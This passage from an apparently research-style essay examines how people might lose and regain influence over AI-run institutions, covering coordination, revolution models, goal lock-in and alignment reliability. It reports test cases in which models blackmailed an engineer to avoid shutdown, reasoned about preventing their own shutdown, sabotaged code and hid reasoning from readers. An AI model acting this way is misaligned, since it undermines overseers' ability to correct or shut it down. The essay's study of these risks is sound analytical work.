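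A country could reserve far fewer jobs for people if it wanted to preserve their influence rather than their wages. Legislators, judges, jurors and military commanders are a tiny part of the workforce, so keeping people in those roles would reduce output only slightly, even if AI could do the work better. Waiting for people to decide could do more harm, especially in war. They would also need to understand an AI system's proposals well enough to refuse them, since a judge who signs every draft has no influence. As with compulsory practice, people would have to pass the law reserving these roles before they lost their influence.

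## Loss of the capacity to coordinate

Taxing capital that no person owns, or reserving the courts for human judges, would require many people to push for the same thing at the same time. If people lost the ability to act together, they could all want influence back and know what to do with it, yet still not get it.

Coordination can fail among citizens, who may each wait for the others to move first, and among governments and firms, which may be unable to give up AI because any rival that kept it would gain on them. Once enough citizens have joined in, they have little reason to drop out, but rivals that agree to give up AI still have a reason to cheat, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. Even if a population were completely united in wanting to give up AI, its government might therefore be too afraid of falling behind its rivals to do so.

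### What people need before they act together

People planning a protest have to know that others want the same thing, and that those others know it too. They also need ways to communicate, organizations that can plan and negotiate, and some trust that the rest will turn up. AI could weaken all of these without anyone intending it.

Shared knowledge depends partly on shared news. When most of a country watched the same evening bulletin, viewers could assume that their neighbors had seen it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might come to rely on AI systems for news and analysis tailored to each person. Two neighbors angry about energy prices might then read different, equally accurate stories, and neither would learn that the other was angry. Communication could also suffer if AI assistants summarized everyone's messages and left out a stranger's invitation to a meeting.

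Organizations often grow out of places where people meet for other reasons. Labor unions formed in factories and mines, but people without jobs would have no workplace to meet in and no labor to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues also picture AI companions in roles that coworkers, advisors and partners now fill. Someone with a patient AI friend may feel less need for a choir or a church, where people find out whom they can rely on. However, people without jobs would have far more time to organize.

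People find it harder to trust each other when fake people are easy to create. An organizer with 10,000 online pledges to join a march would not know how many came from real people, and activists could make this worse themselves. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026) ask whether campaigners should be flooding legislators with AI-generated messages from supposed constituents in *AI for Democracy Movements*, their summary of a December 2025 workshop of activists, technologists and social scientists. The participants agreed that nothing replaces personal relationships, and some feared that heavy use of AI would weaken them. Participants also expected AI to help organizers analyze information and keep in touch with supporters. Chenoweth and colleagues leave open which effect will be larger.

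People can build independent organizations quickly, even after decades without them. Polish workers founded the trade union Solidarity in September 1980, after more than thirty years of communist rule, and about ten million people had joined a year later. The government banned it, but in 1989 it won nearly every seat it could contest. Poles had shipyards and churches to meet in, though, and a population disempowered by AI might have to create such places first.

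### How one person can stop a protest

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how little may separate a passive population from an active one. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the model applies equally to a strike or a peaceful protest.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still protest, but nobody would be willing to join just one other, so the protest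 would end there.

A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Decades of quiet could mean that people are content, or that they lack one person whose action would prompt others to act.

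If *F*(*x*) is the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the number protesting at step *t*, then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

The protest stops growing when *r* equals *F*(*r*). In the second crowd this happens at one protester and also at 100. If all 100 people were already protesting, each would see 99 others and have no reason to leave. The crowd could therefore sustain a full protest but has no way to reach one.

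The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Granovetter also considers a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 25. The protest stops at about 4 people if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins if it is 13.

Thresholds also change as people age, move or lose their tempers. Suppose that chance gives each of the 100 people a new threshold every year, with every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. The chance that all of them join in a given year is then

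$$\frac{1}{101}\left(1+\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percent. Thirty quiet years in a row would be unremarkable, with a probability of 44 percent, but the chance of at least one full protest in a century is 93 percent. These figures do not carry over to a whole country, because the chance that literally everyone joins shrinks as the crowd grows. They do show how a population can look incapable of acting for a generation while its yearly chance of acting stays the same.

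For the loss to be permanent, thresholds would have to rise and stay high. If they ranged from 0 to 199 in the same crowd, half the people would never join, whatever the others did, and on average only about one person would act in a given year. AI might raise thresholds this far by making people more isolated or afraid. But it would have to affect nearly everyone, because a few hundred people who still trusted one another could start a protest that others would join.

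### Revolutions that surprised everyone

The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why people who dislike their government may have high thresholds. People gain by being known to support a popular side, but they also suffer when they hide what they think. Suppose, to keep the mathematics simple, that both effects grow in straight lines. A person then declares against the government once the share of others expected to do so is above

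$$S^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{a}\left(x - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *x* is the person's private opposition, from 0 for none to 1 for total, *a* is how much reputation matters to them and *b* is how much honesty matters. If reputation matters twice as much as honesty, even a total opponent waits until a quarter of the population has spoken out. Nobody would speak out in a country made up entirely of such people, even though everyone wanted change. Total opponents who care more about honesty than reputation speak first, and a leaked poll or an unexpectedly large march can persuade the rest to speak out.

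Such a government looks secure even to people well placed to judge it. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

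Kuran later used the same theory to explain the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. That January, the East German leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall might still be standing in 50 or 100 years. In the autumn, people in Leipzig began to march on Monday evenings after prayers in a church. About 70,000 came on October 9 and more than 100,000 a week later, as each march made the next one seem safer. The Wall opened on November 9. In a survey a few months later, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

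This history is evidence against a permanent loss of influence, because in each case the chance of recovery was far higher than almost anyone could see. But the sample is biased, since it leaves out populations that stayed silent for centuries. Kuran's theory also requires people who privately want change, and a population that had stopped wanting influence would have none. In Leipzig, people could see for themselves how many others were marching. If people learned about one another's opinions only through AI systems, those systems could make the opposition seem too small for anyone to act.

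### More protests with fewer results

Large protest movements have become more common but less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 96 nonviolent campaigns to remove a national leader or win independence that began between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade. About 65 percent of such campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent have since 2010. "Success" means that the campaign achieved its goal within a year of its peak, so these figures miss slower effects. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* puts the failure rate of mass movements for democracy since 2010 much higher, at about 90 percent, presumably because it counts a narrower group of movements or uses a stricter standard.

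Chenoweth thinks the decline is due more to changes in the movements than to cleverer governments. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of a country's population in the 1990s, but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Social media lets organizers fill a square at short notice without first building an organization that can negotiate or keep a strike going. Recent movements were also more likely to have violent fringes, which tend to put off supporters. A later report, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025), attributes the decline at least partly to autocratic governments that have kept the benefits of new technology for themselves.

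If social media has had this effect, AI might take it further, making protests even easier to start and organizations even harder to sustain. But people have not lost the ability to mobilize. According to *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, young people's protests have recently toppled some governments and forced reforms on others. In September 2025, protesters in Nepal brought down the prime minister within two days. Thousands of them then debated his replacement on Discord, a chat service for gamers, and the candidate they chose took office that week.

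Successful resistance campaigns have relied heavily on officials and soldiers who changed sides. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. One reason they give is that soldiers and civil servants are more willing to defect to people who are not trying to kill them. Nepstad (2012) reports their estimate that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. This probably refers to odds, in which case a defection would raise a 20 percent chance of success to 92 percent. The figure overstates the effect of defection if soldiers tend to abandon governments that are already losing.

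The comparison with violent campaigns is also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the data and found misreported results and conclusions that changed under reasonable alternative assumptions. They see no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. Their criticism does not apply to the decline since 2010, or to the simpler point that AI police would have no soldiers who could defect. The lack of possible defectors would make an organized population less likely to win, but would not stop people from organizing.

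### Whether people would drift without a fight

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that worsens the loss of influence. In these accounts, lost income weakens people's votes, weaker votes allow worse laws, and nobody organizes to stop it. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt companies' training data. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit studios' use of AI, and won protections.

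Jedlička expects some people to defend AI just as fiercely, because their jobs depend on it or because they are attached to an AI companion. This could lead to open conflict between the two camps instead of a slow decline. AI will also probably spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, whose laws and institutions differ. A country where people had kept their influence could then help others regain it, much as a navigator from Satawal helped the Hawaiians relearn traditional navigation.

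Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the loss and coordinate to stop it, and answered "Not necessarily." They argue that companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profits on shaping laws and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. They could also point out that the machine breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of those revolts were often short-lived.

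Their best answer is that competition between countries could defeat even a movement that had won an election. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military rivalry limits what societies can become, even if each can choose differently for a while.

Jedlička's objection is stronger against the idea that people would lose their influence quietly than against the claim that the loss would last, because most of the resistance in the paper happens while people still have jobs, unions and votes. But Jedlička also allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time and then end in sudden unrest, which is how recovery would look if Kuran is right. Jedlička adds that a superintelligent AI might foresee such unrest, and a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades.

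American politics in 2026 partly supports Jedlička. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law. The politicians behind the bill are reacting to a loss of control before it happens, the kind of feedback Jedlička found missing. The bill is much weaker evidence about recovery, because its supporters still have a legislature that can bind every company in the country.

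### Rivals who cannot stop alone

Rivals may keep AI even if all of them would rather give it up. Suppose two countries have each handed their government to AI. If both take back control, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both keep the AI, each gets 2. If only one takes back control, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Whatever the other does, each country is better off keeping the AI, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

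Countries that expect to deal with each other for years can sometimes escape this trap. If each threatens to go back to AI permanently once the other cheats, a country that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It therefore has no reason to cheat if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. This assumes that the victim notices within a year and can still catch up. If a single year with much better AI gave a country a permanent lead, the victim could not close the gap by going back to AI.

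Arms treaties depend heavily on inspection. The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran a huge secret weapons program for nearly two decades. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in four years. An inspector can find a large data center more easily than a vial of anthrax, but cannot tell from outside whether its computers are running a hospital or a government ministry.

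Companies may also break the law by agreeing to slow down together. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

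The lawsuit's allegation has not been proven, but fear of such cases could discourage executives from even discussing a slowdown with one another. Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to sell less and charge more, and a joint slowdown can look much the same to a customer. A legislature could remove this obstacle by granting an exemption, or make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company. Rivalry between countries is harder to remove because no legislature has authority over all of them.

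### AI as mediator and enforcer

AI might also help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support, the members criticized it, and the AI revised it.

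Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the AI's mediation, but did not rise when people only exchanged views. The revised statements also took account of the minority's criticisms. These were modest gains among people who had nothing at stake, and endorsing a statement is much easier than joining a strike. Still, a mediator of this kind could show people that others want the same thing, which Kuran's silent opponents don't know, though a dishonest one could also persuade them that they are alone.

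Kulveit and colleagues recommend tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. A conditional pledge is a simple tool of this kind. In Granovetter's second crowd, each person could promise to protest if the other 99 did. An AI system could collect the promises privately and announce the protest once it had all 100, so the crowd would go from one protester to 100 at once. Organizers would need proof that each pledge came from a real person. They would also have to trust the system completely, because it would hold a list of every potential protester.

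Conditional pledges are less useful to rivals. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still have not. Even if all 44 ratified, each would have to be sure that the others were complying.

AI might solve this problem by enforcing the treaty. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into the AI systems that run their armies and police, so that neither country's forces would help to break it. Each country would have to check this for all the other's systems, which would require researchers to understand an AI system's inner workings well enough to know what it is trying to do. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, and that both sides might want such a treaty to avoid war and economic conflict.

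If this worked, countries could give up AI in government together without trusting one another's leaders, so rivalry would no longer keep them from restoring people's influence. But governments would have to negotiate the treaty, and AI systems might be running those governments by then. Such governments could also agree on terms that kept people out, and their armies and police would enforce those terms just as reliably.

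## Entrenchment of the goals of AI-run institutions

The AI systems running a tax office could keep pursuing goals set decades earlier even if the population was united, had something to bargain with, understood what the office was doing and knew how to run it.

Somebody might deliberately build an institution to keep its goals forever. Goals might also persist without a plan, because replacing the AI system that pursues them costs too much. Unplanned entrenchment fits gradual disempowerment better, since gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seize power. But a government that had already handed its work to AI could deliberately entrench its current goals with little more effort, by deciding they were final. Either way, the goals would stop people from regaining influence only if they ruled out giving it back.

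### How an institution could keep a goal for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who defined lock-in in terms of uncertainty, also explain how an institution could cause it. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work people can, would make it technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

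To entrench a goal, an institution would first have to preserve it exactly. Written laws do this badly, because later readers disagree about what the words meant. A trained AI system is a long list of numbers, which a computer can copy without error. If the system understands what its makers wanted, a stored copy also preserves how they would have applied the goal to cases they never considered.

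An AI-run institution would staff itself with AI systems that pursue its goal. Human officials have careers, families and opinions, so they may change an order a good deal as they carry it out. If the minister, the auditor and the police were all copies of one system, they would have no separate interests or opinions that could lead them to change it.

But AI systems that learn from their work may gradually change. To prevent this, the institution could load an untouched copy from storage, show it what the working systems were doing and ask whether this still served the original goal. If the copy said no, a fresh copy could replace the system that had drifted. The reviewing copy would know nothing about the centuries since it was stored, and would rely on the systems it was judging to inform it. The institution could brief several copies separately and compare their answers, which would make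 it harder for the working systems to keep up a lie.

Finally, the institution would have to remove the causes that have ended earlier regimes: the death of rulers, foreign intervention, new technology and rebellion. AI systems do not age, so the death of rulers would be easy to remove. Loyal AI police might prevent rebellion. Foreign intervention and new technology are harder to rule out, because they depend on the rest of the world. The institution would need to dominate its rivals or have defenses they could never overcome. It would also have to keep getting important inventions before its rivals did, until little was left to invent.

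### Seven copies and a majority vote

Accidental damage is the least of the institution's problems. Suppose it stores seven copies of its AI system, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. Once a year the institution compares the copies and overwrites any that differ from the majority. It can lose the goal only if at least four copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is

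$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{7-k}\approx 3.4\times 10^{-7}$$

or about once in 3 million years. With nine copies, at least five would have to fail together, which would happen about once in 80 million years. The goal would probably be even safer than this, because randomly damaged copies would differ from one another and could not form a majority for any one wrong version.

The calculation is valid only if the copies fail independently. An attacker might find a weakness that all the copies share, or the program that compares them might have a flaw. The last column of the table adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a fault that ruins every copy at once.

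| Copies | Average time until the goal is lost, independent faults only | With a shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 99 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years | 2,500 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years | 9,100 years |
| 7 | 3 million years | 10,000 years |
| 9 | 80 million years | 10,000 years |

Adding copies beyond about five makes almost no difference. The institution would instead have to find and remove faults that the copies share, and it would have thousands of years to do so.

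Majority voting also does not prevent deliberate change. An argument that persuades one copy to reinterpret the goal would probably persuade the other six, since they are identical. A ruler with authority over the system could order a change to all of them. Deliberate change gives people a much better chance of regaining influence than a fault does, because an institution that lost its goal by accident would have no particular reason to give that influence back.

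### A constitution with an AI system to enforce it

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill applies the scheme to a constitution. He imagines a country or alliance that dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then either lets this system run the country or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the system when in doubt. The robots also stop anyone from building robots with different loyalties. The government stores copies of the system in several places and reloads the original to check that later versions have kept its goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

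A single country could do the same within its borders. Its constitution would last if the country later dominated the world, or if defending territory became so much easier than attacking it that no outsider could interfere. MacAskill acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but thinks advanced technology could make such an advantage permanent.

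The people living under such a constitution might not want to change it. MacAskill expects that rulers will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of human children too. A dictator would then not need to watch for dissent, because the population would contain no one who privately hated the government, and the surprise revolutions Kuran describes began with such people.

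Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible, without claiming that it is likely. MacAskill thinks it is fairly likely that somebody will try, because people in power have often tried before. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He adds that rulers can better promote whatever they value by staying in power, and may think it reckless to risk letting fascists take over later.

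There is more evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves than that they succeed. The Catholic Church, for example, wiped out the Cathars but lost much of northern Europe to the Reformation two centuries later. MacAskill himself expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-run future could be by only about a third.

Anthropic already uses a written constitution in training its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and is the company's final authority on that subject. Anthropic can rewrite the document and train the next model on the new version, so it is not an attempt at lock-in. The company also warns that Claude might not always behave as the document describes, which would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to make a constitution permanent.

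### Whether anyone can train a goal into AI reliably

Deliberate entrenchment requires reliable alignment, meaning that the AI system has the goal its makers intended and acts on it in situations they did not foresee. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is not confident that alignment is this reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

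Some training does carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations only reduced misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent of cases. Training on examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

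The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset 28 times smaller, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. That model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on cases like the test had improved test results but not reduced misbehavior in separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later training by trial and error.

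These results are compatible with Lindsey's assessment, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for exceptions and found several. But even their best results fall far short of what an eternal institution would need. A system that gives in to temptation in 1 percent of tests would do so very often if it ran a country, and nobody can test how it would behave after 10,000 years of new circumstances. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. An original copy might therefore explain the constitution perfectly to later officials without acting on it.

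Checking the goal before making it permanent may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning could miss more of what it is doing.

Better alignment methods may come quickly, partly because AI can help find them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public tests for the agents to aim at, and researchers keep discovering new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*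 (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Unreliable alignment makes it hard to entrench a particular goal, but it gives a disempowered population little protection. A computer copies a badly trained AI system as exactly as a well-trained one. If the people who wrote a constitution accidentally trained their system to value order above everything in it, the copies, votes and reviews would all preserve that priority. People would benefit only if the goal was unstable as well as wrong, so that the institution's behavior changed as the world did. Some of those changes might give people a chance to regain influence, though they could do nothing to create that chance.

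### Immortal institutions that change anyway

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes the underlying claim, that history is malleable at first and becomes rigid later, as contentious. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his own earlier argument that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years.

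In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson makes the more specific objection to MacAskill's book that an institution that never dies can still change its values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet programmers keep changing it, and it "rots", working less and less well over time.

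Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that firms and nations change largely because new people take them over, which would not happen in an institution staffed by copies of the same AI. They add that old software stops working because the computers and programs around it change, while the stored file can remain unchanged.

An AI-run institution could preserve its goal perfectly and still come to act in ways that nobody chose, because changes in the world can make the goal ambiguous. Suppose a government in 2040 gives an AI-run ministry the permanent goal of keeping unemployment below 5 percent. By 2140, nobody has a job or expects one. The ministry might invent pointless work for everyone, define leisure as employment, or conclude that its task is over. An original copy of the AI from 2040 could choose among these readings, but that would be a new decision, and its makers might have disagreed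 about it themselves.

Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world. Immortals can compete indefinitely, as bacteria do, and a sudden takeover would require one AI system to get far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on a single system. In it, a small lead for one country or alliance grows into dominance because AI speeds up its own development. Whether AI would do so is still disputed, but countries could also entrench their institutions separately if none could conquer the others.

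Hanson fears well-meaning regulators more. In his book, MacAskill recommends that humanity spend a long period reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, with institutions strong enough to limit competition between cultures in the meantime. Hanson replies that institutions with that much power could themselves freeze society's values, probably sooner than competition would. MacAskill had acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent worse lock-in. Hanson's warning is especially relevant to gradual disempowerment because his scenario requires no bad intentions. A legislature could give AI systems the power to protect a decent compromise, and later generations could be unable to change it.

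### Systems that cost too much to replace

In March 2020 Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many states ran unemployment insurance on software so old that it could not calculate a separate supplement for each worker, so Congress added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Most recipients received more than they had earned at work. There was no time to replace the decades-old programs, so they limited what Congress could do, though nobody had ever decided that they should.

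Governments may not replace such systems even when they have time to. In 2024 the US Internal Revenue Service still kept individual taxpayers' records in a system it had built in the 1960s. It had spent billions of dollars on one large attempt to modernize its computers before abandoning it in the 1990s.

A system can survive even when everyone would be better off without it. Suppose that replacing a ministry's AI system would cost 10 units once and bring the public a benefit of 2 units every year. The change would pay for itself in five years. But a minister who expects three years in office sees a cost of 10 and a benefit of 6, and leaves the system alone, as does every later minister. If the cost also rises by 5 percent a year because more systems come to depend on this one, a replacement made after 20 years would take 13 years to pay for itself, and one made after 50 years would take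 57. Replacement would then get steadily harder, as permanence requires, although nobody had tried to prevent it.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about this kind of dependence among American companies using Chinese AI models, which companies like because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs say in their report that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They want to restrict the models, so they have a reason to emphasize the difficulty, but earlier experience makes their estimate plausible. In July 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, and gave them until the end of 2027.

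Seven years is a long time for a company, but it is far from permanent. The British government could also order the removal, which a disempowered population could not do. And replacing software may be getting easier, as the rapid translation of Bun suggests. If AI makes switching easier faster than new connections make it harder, unplanned entrenchment will weaken with time.

However, a replacement that is easy to build may keep the old system's goals. The easiest way to test a new system is to check that it makes the same decisions as the old one, much as Bun's developers ran the old program's tests on the translation. A tax office that tested this way could replace its AI system every year and still be auditing the same towns a century later. To change the goal, somebody has to decide what the new system should do differently and stop using the old results as the standard.

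An AI system might also resist replacement even if nobody designed it to. In an example from the blackmail tests of Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown because it could not serve those interests afterward. The scenario was fictional, and the later model Claude Opus 4.5 never behaved this way in the same tests. But the reasoning applies to almost any goal, so developers have to train against it even in systems meant to be temporary.

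### Constitutions and wills

People have often tried to bind later generations, usually without much success. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied constitutions written since 1789. About half were gone within 19 years, and only about a fifth lasted 50. If the chance of replacement were the same every year, 16 percent would last that long, so old constitutions seem only slightly safer than young ones. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, which suggests that rigid ones are more likely to be replaced in a crisis.

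Some constitutions contain clauses that nobody may amend. Germany's constitution has protected human dignity and democracy this way since 1949, though another article allows the German people to replace the whole document. Honduras made its ban on second presidential terms unamendable in 1982. In 2015 its Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not apply, and the president won a second term in 2017.

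Courts have also changed the terms of old trusts. Stephen Girard, a rich Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left money for a boarding school for poor white boys without fathers. The school followed that rule for 120 years. After a long legal fight and months of protests outside its walls, federal courts made it admit black boys in 1968. Girard's money continued to fund the school, which now taught pupils his will had deliberately excluded.

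In each of these cases, the people who had to enforce an old decision had not made it. The Honduran and American judges had their own views and interests, and a public to answer to. AI enforcement is meant to remove this weakness, so the short lives of human constitutions are weaker evidence against AI lock-in than they first appear. They are better evidence about unplanned entrenchment, at least where people still decide whether to keep a system, because they show how often people have accepted the disruption of replacing something as important as a constitution.

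### Expiry dates, reviews and a power to amend

Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead could not govern the living. An expiry date shifts the burden from people who want to end an institution to those who want to keep it, who then need to win consent to renew it.

Britain has used expiry dates to control its army since 1689. The law that lets officers punish soldiers for disobeying orders lapses unless Parliament renews it, originally about once a year and now at least every five years. A legislature could likewise set a date on which an AI-run agency loses its authority and its access to computers. But Parliament always renews the army's law because it would not want to be without an army. A country that could not collect taxes without its AI system would have just as little choice, so an expiry date is only useful if another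 system or trained people are ready to take over.

A scheduled review is less drastic, because the institution continues unless people vote to change it. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to rewrite the state constitution, and in 2017 more than 80 percent said no. Such votes can still succeed after repeated refusals. Suppose a population votes every ten years on whether to take its institutions back, with a 5 percent chance of a yes each time. It would have a 40 percent chance of taking them back within a century and a 92 percent chance within five centuries. If the chance of a yes halved after each vote, because fewer people remembered any other system, the population would have only about a 10 percent chance of ever taking them back.

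People could also use AI enforcement to protect their own power. MacAskill's constitution could include a clause requiring the AI system to accept any amendment that people pass by a fair vote. The copies, comparisons and reviews would then preserve the right to change everything else. Even makers of a constitution who were confident in their values might want such a clause. MacAskill argues in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that locking in today's best guesses risks entrenching errors that nobody can see yet.

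A little evidence suggests that training can encourage the necessary deference. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results when they produced training examples by instructing the model to argue openly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Training on these examples reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent. The tests concerned blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, so they do not show whether a model would obey an amendment that went against its main goal.

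The clause would have to specify who can vote, since a ruler able to design citizens could create a loyal majority. It would also have to bind the AI system not to manipulate voters, which is harder to check than whether it counted their votes correctly. People also could not be sure that a power they had never used still worked. To test it, they could hold a real vote every few years on something small, such as a public holiday, with the AI system arguing for the other side, and see whether the system carried out the result.

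## How the losses block each other's repair, and whether obedient AI would help

People could repair most of these losses, but they would usually need something that another loss takes away. Retraining tax assessors takes money and an organization to run the courses. People can't organize around a demand until they understand their institutions well enough to know what to demand. Workers regain leverage only if they have skills that somebody would miss. A population that had lost all of these things might have nothing to start with, even though it could have recovered any one of them by using the rest.

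Suppose that skills, understanding, leverage and coordination each have a 10 percent chance of returning in any decade. If each one stays once it has returned, a population regains all four after about 200 years on average. Now suppose that each fades within the decade without the other three to support it. All four then have to return in the same decade, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. People would still recover eventually, because that chance never falls, but the average wait would be 100,000 years instead of 200.

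### An attempt to restore human judges

A hypothetical country has left its courts to AI systems for 40 years. They decide two million cases a year, each cheaply and within minutes. Voters nevertheless elect a parliament that promised to bring back human judges, and it passes a law to do so.

If a judge can decide 400 cases a year, the country needs 5,000 judges. The youngest former judges are in their seventies, but AI tutors could teach recruits from old judgments. The first 500 might be ready after eight years, enough to handle a tenth of the cases. This approach is slow, but it works as long as parliament keeps funding it.

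The main problem arises once the 500 judges start hearing cases, because AI systems have written most of the country's statutes and contracts. A judge who can't understand them has to ask an AI system what they mean, and ends up signing the ruling it drafts. AI could write a simpler legal code, but somebody would have to decide which differences between the old and new codes mattered, and the country has hardly any lawyers who could advise on that.

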